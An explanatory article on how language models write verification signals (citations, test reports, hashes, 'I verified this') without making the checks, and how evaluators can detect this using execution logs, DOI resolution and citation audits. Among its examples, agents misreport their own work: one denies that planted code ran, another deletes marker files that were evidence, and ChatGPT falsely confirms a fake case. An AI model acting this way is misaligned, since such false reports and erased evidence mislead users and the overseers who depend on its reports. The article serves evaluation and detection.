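# How language models imitate verification signals, and how to tell whether a check was really made

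## What verification signals are and how a model can write one without the check

A verification signal is any text that readers take as evidence that something was checked. Examples include references, test logs, hashes and the words "I verified this". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write all of these whether or not any check took place. The best-known early case is a 2023 New York lawsuit.

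Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his side. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) that the prompts included "provide case law" and "show me more cases". One of the cases ChatGPT produced was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a docket number, a panel of named judges and a citation to the Federal Reporter, the printed series of federal appeals decisions. The case does not exist. Its docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and its citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*.

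Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases, both carried it. This assurance was a second verification signal and, like the citation, was written without a check. It may not have misled anyone, because it is unclear when Schwartz asked. His affidavit in May suggested that he asked before one of the filings, but his declaration in June put the exchange after the cases were already in front of the court.

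Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca also gave a verification signal without making the check. He signed the brief under penalty of perjury after reviewing it for style, without reading any of the decisions it cited. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. A lawyer's signature is as easy to write as a chatbot's assurance, but the lawyer can be penalized if the check wasn't made.

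Courts have seen many such filings since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 1,398 cases in May 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it had passed 2,000 by November, with more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. With few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material. The count therefore reflects what judges noticed and doesn't measure how often models fabricate material.

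### Form, substance and four kinds of signal

Schwartz told the court that the fake cases had "various indicia of reliability", including captions, plausible judges and authentic-sounding legal analysis. These features are all form, which is how a signal looks. Substance is the existing source, executed action or secret key that would make the signal true. A signal is backed when its substance exists and matches it, and unbacked when the substance is missing.

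A signal can be backed without being correct, since the model may really have run a test that tests the wrong thing. A signal is called "unbacked" regardless of how it came about, so the word does not imply a lie.

References are the most familiar kind of signal. They include titles, case citations, web addresses and DOIs (digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers register for articles). A reference is backed if the work exists and fits the details given, even if the work doesn't support the claim. A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. A real title joined to another work's authors also counts as fabricated. A metadata error is a wrong detail, such as a year, venue or DOI, in a reference to a real and identifiable work. The fake *Varghese* opinion contained both kinds of error. It cited *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, which does not exist, at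 a page where the Federal Reporter prints *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. It also cited *In re PPI Enterprises*, a real Third Circuit decision, as a Second Circuit decision.

Reports of actions include sentences like "I ran the tests", as well as pasted logs, timings and tables of results. They are backed if the action took place and returned what the report contains. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between a report and the event with an agent, a model that acts through software, whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked". The outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database.

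Integrity strings are hashes, signatures and identifiers such as run numbers. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file, so its backing is a file that yields exactly that fingerprint. An identifier needs a matching entry in the issuer's records, and a signature needs a secret key. A message authentication code is a tag that software computes from a message and a secret key. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that forging one means producing a new message and tag that pass verification without access to the key. A model that writes a random-looking tag has not forged anything in this sense, because the tag fails verification. It can convince only a reader who doesn't run the verification.

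The plainest verification signals are statements of checking, such as "I verified this", "all sources confirmed" and ChatGPT's "does indeed exist". They also occur in a model's written reasoning, where a line that states the result of a check, such as "none matches, drop", is called a verdict. A statement of checking is backed if a check came before it and had the stated result. A reference can be backed without a check, because a model can reproduce a correct citation from memory. If the model then adds "I looked this up", that statement is unbacked even though the citation is correct.

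### Why the form is cheap and the check is not

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

After a model writes "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d", digits as a group get nearly all the probability, because a page number comes next in legal text. If the case appeared many times in the training text, one number is much more likely than the others. For a case that appeared rarely or never, the probability spreads over many numbers, the software picks one of them, and the result looks exactly like a true citation. The model then adds a court and a year in the same way, without looking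 anything up in the Federal Reporter at any step.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the difference between pattern and arbitrary fact into a formula. They divide plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. They then build a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Calling the classifier's error rate err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") and the share of errors in the model's own output err, they prove that

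err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training data gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after initial training. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

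Spelling follows patterns, so err_iiv is close to zero and the formula implies almost no minimum error rate. Birthdays don't follow patterns, and page numbers mostly don't either. A model can therefore punctuate a reference correctly but give the wrong page numbers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year, but all three answers sounded like computer science dissertations. One answer was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", supposedly written at MIT in 2007.

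The same analysis gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has just finished that training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid such errors by abstaining, which means writing that it does not know, has no source or could not run the check. But a model that always abstained would be useless.

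A check requires an action beyond writing text, such as querying a catalogue, running a program or computing a hash, and that takes time and money, whereas a model can write "I verified the package" in a handful of tokens. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports an audit of six models that installed research software whose publishers had supplied signatures and similar proofs of origin. None ran a verification command. Only one model opened the proofs repeatedly, in about one trial in forty. The cost of all its trials came to $4.11 for each trial in which it opened any. That figure overstates the price of a single check, because most of the money went on trials in which the model opened none, and the average trial cost about ten cents. The most expensive model, at a dollar a trial, opened none of the proofs in 50 trials.

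### The stages of training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and each offers a different route by which signals can come loose from checks.

A base model is trained only to predict the text in a very large collection of documents, so it learns what references, logs and hashes look like. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then turns it into an assistant by training it to reproduce example answers or transcripts. If an example contains "I checked the source", the model learns to write that sentence, whether or not the person or program that wrote the example had checked anything.

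Preference training moves the model towards answers that people or a grading model prefer. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. A grader is any person, program or model that scores answers in training or evaluation. A grader who sees only the answer sees the form of its verification signals, but not whether the checks were made. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the outcome, such as whether code passes hidden tests, and gives the reward. The reward then depends on substance, but only on what the program inspects. For example, code can pass the hidden tests even if the message around it describes a review that never happened.

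To find out what a training stage does to a model, researchers need copies from before and after it. Commercial models available only over the internet come without their base versions, so, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, nobody can separate the effect of later training from the model's other peculiarities. Open model families include these copies. That study uses copies from successive stages of two Tülu 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses copies from successive stages of Olmo 3 to study whether models' explanations of their own behaviour are accurate.

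### Tool calls, harnesses and execution logs

A model cannot run a test by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request, in an agreed format, for an action such as running code or fetching a page. The software around the model, called the harness, detects the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The harness also supplies the prompts and determines when a task ends.

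The model writes both the tool call and the later sentence "all tests passed", but only the call causes anything to run. To find out afterwards whether the tests ran, an evaluator needs the execution log, the harness's own record of the commands it ran and the results they returned. The model cannot write to this log. A transcript is less reliable because it mixes the tool results with the model's own words. Some harnesses also issue an execution receipt, a record of one tool call signed with a key the model does not have.

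*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why the log has to be out of the model's reach. Its experiments planted files that a program would load in place of the intended software module. In one trial, an agent built on the model glm-5.3 denied in its final report that the planted file had ever run, while an independent audit recorded 19 executions. In another, an agent built on gpt-5.6-luna deleted the marker file left by the planted code. The workspace would then have looked clean to anyone inspecting it, but the file system logs still held the evidence.

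Evaluators have written rules for comparing a model's report with its log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the step logs show no tool output but the final answer claims an action or result that would have needed a tool. Refusals and statements of intent do not count. *ReasFlow* (2026) is stricter. Its grading instructions give an experiment report at most 2 points out of 10 for soundness if it comes with neither data files nor execution traces, and treat the report as fabricated "by definition". This rule would also count an honest experiment as fabricated if its records were lost. A grader can reasonably place the burden of proof on the report, but missing records show only that nobody can tell whether the report is backed.

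### Four explanations for an unbacked signal

Even a complete log does not show why a model wrote a verification signal without making the check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about factual questions, where a mismatch with the reference answer does not show what caused it. There are four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

When a model has a knowledge gap, it makes up something in the right format, as with the page number of *Varghese*. If this is the cause, errors should occur mostly on rare facts and become less common once the model gets the fact from a catalogue.

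A model that imitates example text writes the words of a check because such words usually appear at that point in the text it learned from. Programmers often end a message about a fix with "tests pass", and a model that has read thousands of these messages may end its own the same way. This can happen even when the model isn't missing any particular fact, and the remedy is to change the examples it learns from.

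One explanation is that training rewarded answers with the signal more than answers without it. Kalai and colleagues give the simplest version. If a grader awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Similarly, a grader that gives extra credit for citations without opening them would favour an answer with unbacked references over one with none. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to change what the grader rewards.

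Intent to deceive is the most demanding of the four, because the model must have information that the signal is false and write it anyway to make the reader believe it. Halstead and Westover note that when a model without visible reasoning claims work it did not do, it can be unclear whether the cause is deliberate deception, hallucination or a bias towards pleasing the user. Sometimes a model states the intent outright in its written reasoning, which settles the matter. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes such cases as real but rare.

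These explanations can all be true at once. A model may first learn a phrase by imitation, reward may then strengthen it, and a gap in the model's knowledge may lead it to use the phrase.

### One answer with four signals

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that imports patient records, and gets this reply. Everything in the reply is fictional, including the article.

> The importer now rejects two-digit years, as Harlow and Petrie recommend ("Ambiguous Dates in Clinical Records", *Journal of Data Practice* 12, 2019, pp. 44–61). I ran the full test suite and all 212 tests passed. The SHA-256 hash of the release file is 9f2c…e71b. I double-checked everything above.

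| Signal | Kind | What an evaluator has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow and Petrie, 2019 | Reference | A catalogue or the journal's own contents, for an article with these authors, title, year and pages; then the article itself, for the recommendation |
| "all 212 tests passed" | Report of an action | The execution log, for a run of the full suite after the last change to the code, with 212 passes |
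| 9f2c…e71b | Integrity string | The release file, to compute its hash again and compare every character |
| "I double-checked everything above" | Statement of checking | The execution log, for a second look at the article, the tests and the hash before the reply went out |

The last row can fail even when the others hold. The article may exist, the tests may have passed and the hash may match, while the log contains no request for the article. Or the log may show that the agent searched the catalogue for the article, found nothing, and cited it anyway. In that case the agent made a check, but the result contradicts its answer.

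## Checking that a cited work, DOI or web address exists

To check a reference such as the fictional Harlow and Petrie article, an evaluator first splits it into authors, title, journal, year, pages and any identifier, because a model can get some of these right and others wrong. Splitting a reference badly can make a real work seem not to exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched two large indexes for the titles of 111 million references from scientific papers, and 4.9 percent had no match. Removing entries that were probably not academic works cut the share to 2.33 percent, and extracting the remaining titles again cut it to 1.54 percent. More than two thirds of the original failures came from references that were not academic or that the software had split badly.

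### Resolving the identifier

A DOI consists of a prefix for the registrant (usually a publisher), a slash and a suffix that the registrant chooses. Resolving a DOI means using the DOI system to find the page it leads to. Until it is resolved, a well-formed DOI doesn't show that the work exists, because a model can write a familiar prefix and a plausible suffix just as it can write a plausible page number. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a citation to a supposed article on single-session mental health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed first author has published on that subject and with the listed co-authors. The volume fits the year, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs. But the DOI does not resolve, and the article does not exist.

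A dead DOI doesn't prove that the work is missing, though. Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20 percent of the references were fabricated. The rest were to real publications, but 45 percent of those contained errors, often an incorrect or invalid DOI.

A DOI that resolves may still lead to an unrelated paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that one model gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another model paired a real immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics paper. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, numbers its records in sequence, so almost any number of the right length belongs to some paper.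 Many publishers also number their DOIs in sequence, so one wrong digit can lead to a neighbouring article.

### Comparing the record and searching further

The evaluator therefore compares the title, authors and year with the record that the identifier leads to. Two papers can have almost the same title, so Topaz and colleagues used software to find titles at least 90 percent similar and then reviewed every candidate by hand. The author list needs a separate check, because among 7,478 references with a real title and a working identifier, only 51.7 percent listed the authors correctly. Typically the model gave the right first author and invented the others.

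If a reference has the correct title, first author and identifier, it still identifies one work, so invented co-authors are a metadata error rather than a fabrication. Studies often draw this line differently. Zhao and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues both count a reference as fabricated only if they cannot find its title, so they don't count a real title with another work's authors as fabricated.

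If the identifier fails, the evaluator searches for the title in several indexes, since each has gaps. Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref (the registry for most scholarly DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. OpenAlex alone found 548 real works outside biomedicine. If none of the indexes lists the work, the evaluator can search the cited journal's archive, as Naddaf and Quill did.

A search hit can also mislead. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so a fabricated reference can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these citation-only entries that match no real publication. To confirm that a work exists, the evaluator needs the publisher's record or the work itself.

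For court cases, Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a free tool on the legal site CourtListener that finds the case for a given citation. A version for developers checks whole briefs against more than 18 million citations and flags any it can't find. The evaluator still has to compare case names, because the citation given for the invented case *Varghese* in the Avianca brief would lead to *J.D. v. Azar*. A search for the name would also produce a hit, because Judge Castel's opinion discusses *Varghese* at length. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) addresses how legal databases should represent such invented authorities.

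### Telling a dead link from an invented one

To check a web address, software requests the page and reads the server's status code. Code 404 means the server has no such page. Code 403 means the server refuses access, often because it blocks automated visitors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a real browser to revisit 600 addresses whose status was unclear. They found that 99.7 percent of the addresses with code 403 belonged to working pages or to working sites that blocked access, while almost half of those where the connection had failed were dead.

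If the page is gone, the evaluator looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy shows that the page once existed, so the link is stale. Rao and colleagues count a dead address with no archived copy as hallucinated. This rule is reasonable for a survey but too strict for a single link. The archive lacks some real pages, and it sometimes stores a copy of an error page, which makes an invented address look stale. Before calling one address fabricated, an evaluator should also search the site itself for the page.

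### Choosing a label

| Label | What the evaluator has found |
|---|---|
| Real | The work or its publisher's record, with matching title, authors, year and identifier |
| Metadata error | One identifiable work, but a wrong year, venue, DOI or co-author in the reference |
| Fabricated | No such work in the indexes or in the cited journal's own archive, or a real title with another work's authors |
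| Unverifiable | No record, and no access to the place where the work should be |

Naddaf and Quill show why the last label is necessary. A company's software picked out the 100 most suspicious of some 4,000 publications from 2025, and journalists at *Nature* then checked them by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one publication that didn't seem to exist. The flagged references in another 22 were genuine. The other 13 remained unclear, sometimes because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

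Careful people also disagree when they check citations. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers independently labelled chatbots' citations and agreed on 80.9 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.702, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the reviewers resolved their disagreements, they labelled every article they couldn't retrieve as fabricated, so they could have mislabelled a real but obscure one.

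### A matching score, worked through

Large audits replace much of this judgment with a score. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compares each reference with records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and computes

score = 100 × (0.6 × T + 0.2 × A + 0.2 × Y)

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A is the overlap between the authors' last names, and Y is the agreement between the years. A score of 80 or more labels the match "confirmed", 65 to 79 labels it "probable", and anything lower labels the reference "hallucinated".

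Walters and Wilder published "Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT" in 2023. If a model gives the right authors and year but the title "Fabrication and errors in bibliographic references generated by ChatGPT", the two titles share 8 of their 11 distinct words, so T is 0.73. The score is 43.6 + 20 + 20, or about 84, so the match is confirmed.

Suppose the model also gives the year as 2021. If Y is zero, the score falls to 64 and the reference counts as hallucinated, although any reader could identify the article. With the exact title and year but invented authors, the score is 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, and the reference counts as a confirmed match. Using the score can therefore mean rejecting a reference for a metadata error and accepting a fabricated one. It is useful for sorting thousands of references and deciding which ones a person should look at.

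### How often models fabricate references from memory

Naser asked 10 models from seven developers for references on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no search tools. Naser told them to list at least eight papers and to cite only ones they were confident existed, two demands that can conflict. Naser extracted 69,557 references and reported fabrication rates ranging from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

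These headline rates include "probable" matches as fabricated, although the definitions suggest otherwise, because only references scoring 80 or more are accepted as real. If probable matches are also accepted, the rates fall to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent. Naser had a second model with web search check 75 references from each class, and it judged all 75 confirmed matches, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the "hallucinated" ones to be real. Most of the references counted as fabricated in the headline rates are therefore distorted references to real papers.

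The same check allows a correction for the score's errors. If 4 in 75 probable matches and 67 in 75 references below 65 are fabricated, then

fabricated ≈ (4/75) × probable + (67/75) × below 65

Haiku 4.5 produced 6,834 references, of which 2,326 were probable matches and 1,559 scored below 65. The formula gives 124 + 1,393 = 1,517 fabricated references, or 22.2 percent.

| Model | Headline rate | Rate with probable matches accepted | Corrected rate |
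|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

The corrected rates are rough. They assume that the score is wrong equally often for every model, and the true share behind the 8 in 75 could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent. The checker, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a model and can make mistakes. Even so, the choice of threshold matters far more than this uncertainty, since it more than halves the overall rate.

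Naser also ran a control in which models explained the same topics but were told not to cite specific papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

All ten models fabricated a larger share of references when asked for recent work than when asked for seminal work. The share was highest in structural engineering, which has a smaller presence online, and lowest in AI research. A knowledge gap would produce both patterns, since recent and obscure papers appear less often in training text. Newer models did not always fabricate less. Counting probable matches as real references, the fabrication rate fell from 16.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19.2 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8 percent for Haiku 4.5.

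Naser left out the largest models. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models of many sizes, released between March 2023 and May 2026, and gave them a harder task. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked each model to supply it, with a DOI or PubMed number. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a known fabrication. Some of these passages may have no suitable paper to cite, in which case the best answer would be to decline.

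Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent were fabricated. Another 30.9 percent gave a real title and an identifier that led to it, 12.0 percent gave a real title but no identifier that led to it, and in 1.7 percent the model declined. Only 14.9 percent were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3 percent fabricated and 31.8 percent fully correct. Naser's test let a model name any well-known papers on the topic, while this one required a paper for a particular sentence, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

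Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 percent, but it declined 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 percent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0 percent. A fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

A check of titles and identifiers can miss many wrong author lists. Sonnet 4.5 produced a real title with a working identifier in 76.6 percent of responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 77.6 percent. But only 28.7 percent of Sonnet's author lists were correct, compared with 78.7 percent for Opus.

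The models rarely repeated the fake references in the published passages and mostly invented new ones. The models' titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fakes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A list of known fakes would therefore catch few of them.

### Invented addresses from models that can search

Models with web access still cite addresses that don't work. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses in answers that ten models and agents gave to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions. Depending on the model, between 5.4 and 18.5 percent of the addresses did not work. They count addresses with no archived copy as hallucinated, and these made up 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search and 13.3 percent for the deep-research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's summary gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for these ten models add up to 23,269.

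Deep-research agents search in many steps and write long reports. Rao and colleagues report that the two they tested invented 10.7 percent of their web addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary search. This is weak evidence about deep-research agents in general, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent of its addresses, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

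Whether a dead link has an archived copy hints at where the link came from. About 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, as would be expected if they came from a partly outdated search index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had one. Those models may have written the addresses from memory without opening any page, although each supplied only 300 to 400 addresses.

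Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, mainly because they left out blocked pages. But gaps in the archive raise the reported rates, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

They also collected 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered expert questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2 percent of the addresses did not work, ranging from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. The addresses came from the search tools' own result fields, so the figure mostly measures how out of date the search results were and is weak evidence of how often the models invented addresses.

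When Rao and colleagues let models call a simple link checker while writing, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10 to 20 percent of links remained unclear because of paywalls, blocked access and similar obstacles. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had flagged, in some cases over as many as 14 rounds. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, so that has to be checked separately.

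### Fabricated references in published papers

Authors and editors catch some fabricated references before publication, so the rate in print is far lower than in model output and harder to measure. If 0.27 percent of 10,000 references are fabricated, a checker that catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of genuine references would flag 27 fabricated references and about 100 genuine ones.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the overall share of cited titles that had no match, rather than judging individual references. They studied 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The share was steady until late 2022, which gave them a baseline for ordinary errors, and they attribute the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv,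 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. They estimate a total of 146,932 non-existent references for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to December.

An excess over a baseline doesn't reveal its cause, but the rates were higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation. Their estimate is also cautious in one respect, because they accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even if it is a fabricated reference that has spread.

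Topaz and another group of colleagues published a count of individual cases in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how they searched for references whose identifier led to a record with different details, then looked for the cited title in four indexes. Among 97.1 million references they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, and they estimate that 91 percent of such findings are correct. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026.

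The two audits found very different rates of fabrication. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from what the *Lancet* audit left out. According to Practical Neurology, it excluded references without PubMed identifiers, which are likely to include many invented works. The audit also did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that its method catches.

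The hand check by *Nature* also suggests that "one in 277" is a count of the cases that were easiest to detect. The journalists examined only the 100 most suspicious of some 4,000 publications, yet they confirmed 65, or about one in 60 of the total. The sample covered all subjects, so the comparison with biomedicine is loose.

Both audits found fabricated references spread thinly over many papers. In the *Lancet* audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two. If one of a paper's 50 references is fabricated, an editor who checks five at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it, so screening has to cover the whole list. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent references pass arXiv's moderation, and that 85.3 percent of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version.

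### Fabricated cases in court

The number of court cases is still rising, but more slowly. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. It had gained 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better models and tools.

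The last figure covers just over half a quarter, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. The database includes only fabrications that courts noticed, so a fall could mean that there were fewer fabrications or that lawyers caught more of them before filing.

### When shortcuts fail

Looking up every reference takes time, and Naser tested three ways to reduce the work. One is to ask several models the same question and keep the references on which they agree. The share of titles that matched a real work with a score of 80 or more was 16.5 percent when only one model gave the title, 87.4 percent when two did, and 95.6 percent when three or more did. Agreement helps identify real references because a well-known paper appears with the same details in every model's training text, while invented details vary at random.

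Agreement between models works less well for obscure literature, because it favours famous works and discards a real paper that only one model has learned about. It is also weaker evidence when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, for example, shared far more titles than most pairs. If a fabricated reference has spread through published papers, several models may learn it from them.

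A reference that recurs when one model runs the same prompt several times is more likely to be real. References that appeared in only one of three runs matched a real work 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for those that appeared in at least two. This check fails if the software always picks the most probable token, because every run then gives much the same answer, right or wrong. Even with some randomness, a model can repeat an invented reference. Rao and colleagues describe an early test of ChatGPT by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which a second request returned the same non-existent titles with different years and PubMed numbers.

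A related method is to ask a model several times who wrote a given paper. Rao and colleagues cite work by Agrawal and colleagues, who found that models gave inconsistent authors for fabricated references but recalled who wrote real ones. Results from Topaz and colleagues cast doubt on this as a general test. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets most author lists wrong for real papers, a model can give inconsistent authors for those too.

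Naser's third shortcut is a classifier that reads only the text of the reference. It learned, for example, that references labelled as hallucinated had fewer authors and contained "et al." less often (5 percent, compared with 22 percent of the others). Given one real and one hallucinated reference from a model excluded from its training data, it ranked the pair correctly 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For references from Kimi K2.5, it was correct 67 percent of the time.

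A deeper problem with the classifier is that 58 percent of the "hallucinated" references it was trained on were probable matches, and nearly all of those were real. It has therefore largely learned to recognise distorted references to real papers. It also uses only the form of a reference, so a made-up one can pass as real if the language model adds a few more authors. The classifier can help decide which references to look up first, but the rest still need to be looked up.

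Many people now ask another model whether a reference is real. Rao and colleagues cite GPT-5.2's F1 scores on a benchmark called CiteAudit. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged references that are actually fake. GPT-5.2 scored 96 percent on artificially generated fakes but only 33 percent on real-world cases. A test on artificial fakes can therefore greatly overstate how well a checker works on a real reference list.

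## Checking that a real source supports the claim

An existence check compares a reference with a catalogue record, so it can't show whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. In an example from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), an agent wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91 percent, and it cited an article by its PubMed number. The article exists, but it is an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text, so the only error was citing the wrong article.

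A citation can mislead even when the passage supports the claim, because the model may have written the claim from memory and then attached a passage that agreed with it. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but a company that runs an assistant on its own policy documents needs the answers to change when the documents change. A model that answers from memory may keep giving the old rule and cite the new document for it.

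### Checking one claim at a time

The evaluator first splits the answer into single claims, since one sentence often contains several and the citation at its end may cover only one of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which looks for citation mistakes inside three open-source research systems, discards sentences that need no citation before counting anything.

For each remaining claim, the evaluator finds the exact passage in the source and compares it with the claim. The passage may support the claim, support part of it, contradict it or not address it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives useful rules to the model that judges citations. A source the judge can't obtain doesn't count as a contradiction, and a source that backs only one component of a claim gives partial support. The judge must also keep every condition, date and denominator in the claim, and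 must not fill in missing premises.

Small changes in the strength of a claim are easy to miss. *DeepFact* (2026) gives two versions of a sentence about a study of 245 Duolingo learners. In the original, grit was "among the factors" associated with better listening scores. In the deliberately altered version, grit was the primary factor, while motivation and age had little influence. A reader who skims the source for matching words would find them for either version.

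Numbers need four separate comparisons:

- **Value:** the figure agrees with the source after rounding.
- **Unit:** it measures the same thing, with the same denominator and the same statistic, such as a mean rather than a standard deviation.
- **Population:** it describes the same group under the same conditions.
- **Source:** it is the cited work's own result and not one that the work quotes from elsewhere.

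### A real number about the wrong group

Suppose an assistant writes, "Even frontier models produce a properly cited report for only 17 to 40 percent of research questions", and cites *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones available. The paper is real, tests 14 models as research agents, and contains that range. But the range applies to other models, whose "17–40% task success" the paper compares to "83–100% for frontier models".

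| Part | Claim | Paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 17 to 40 percent | 16.7, 30.0 and 40.0 percent | Match |
| Unit | Share of research questions | Share of queries that produced valid citations | Match |
| Population | Frontier models | Three open-source models | Contradicted |
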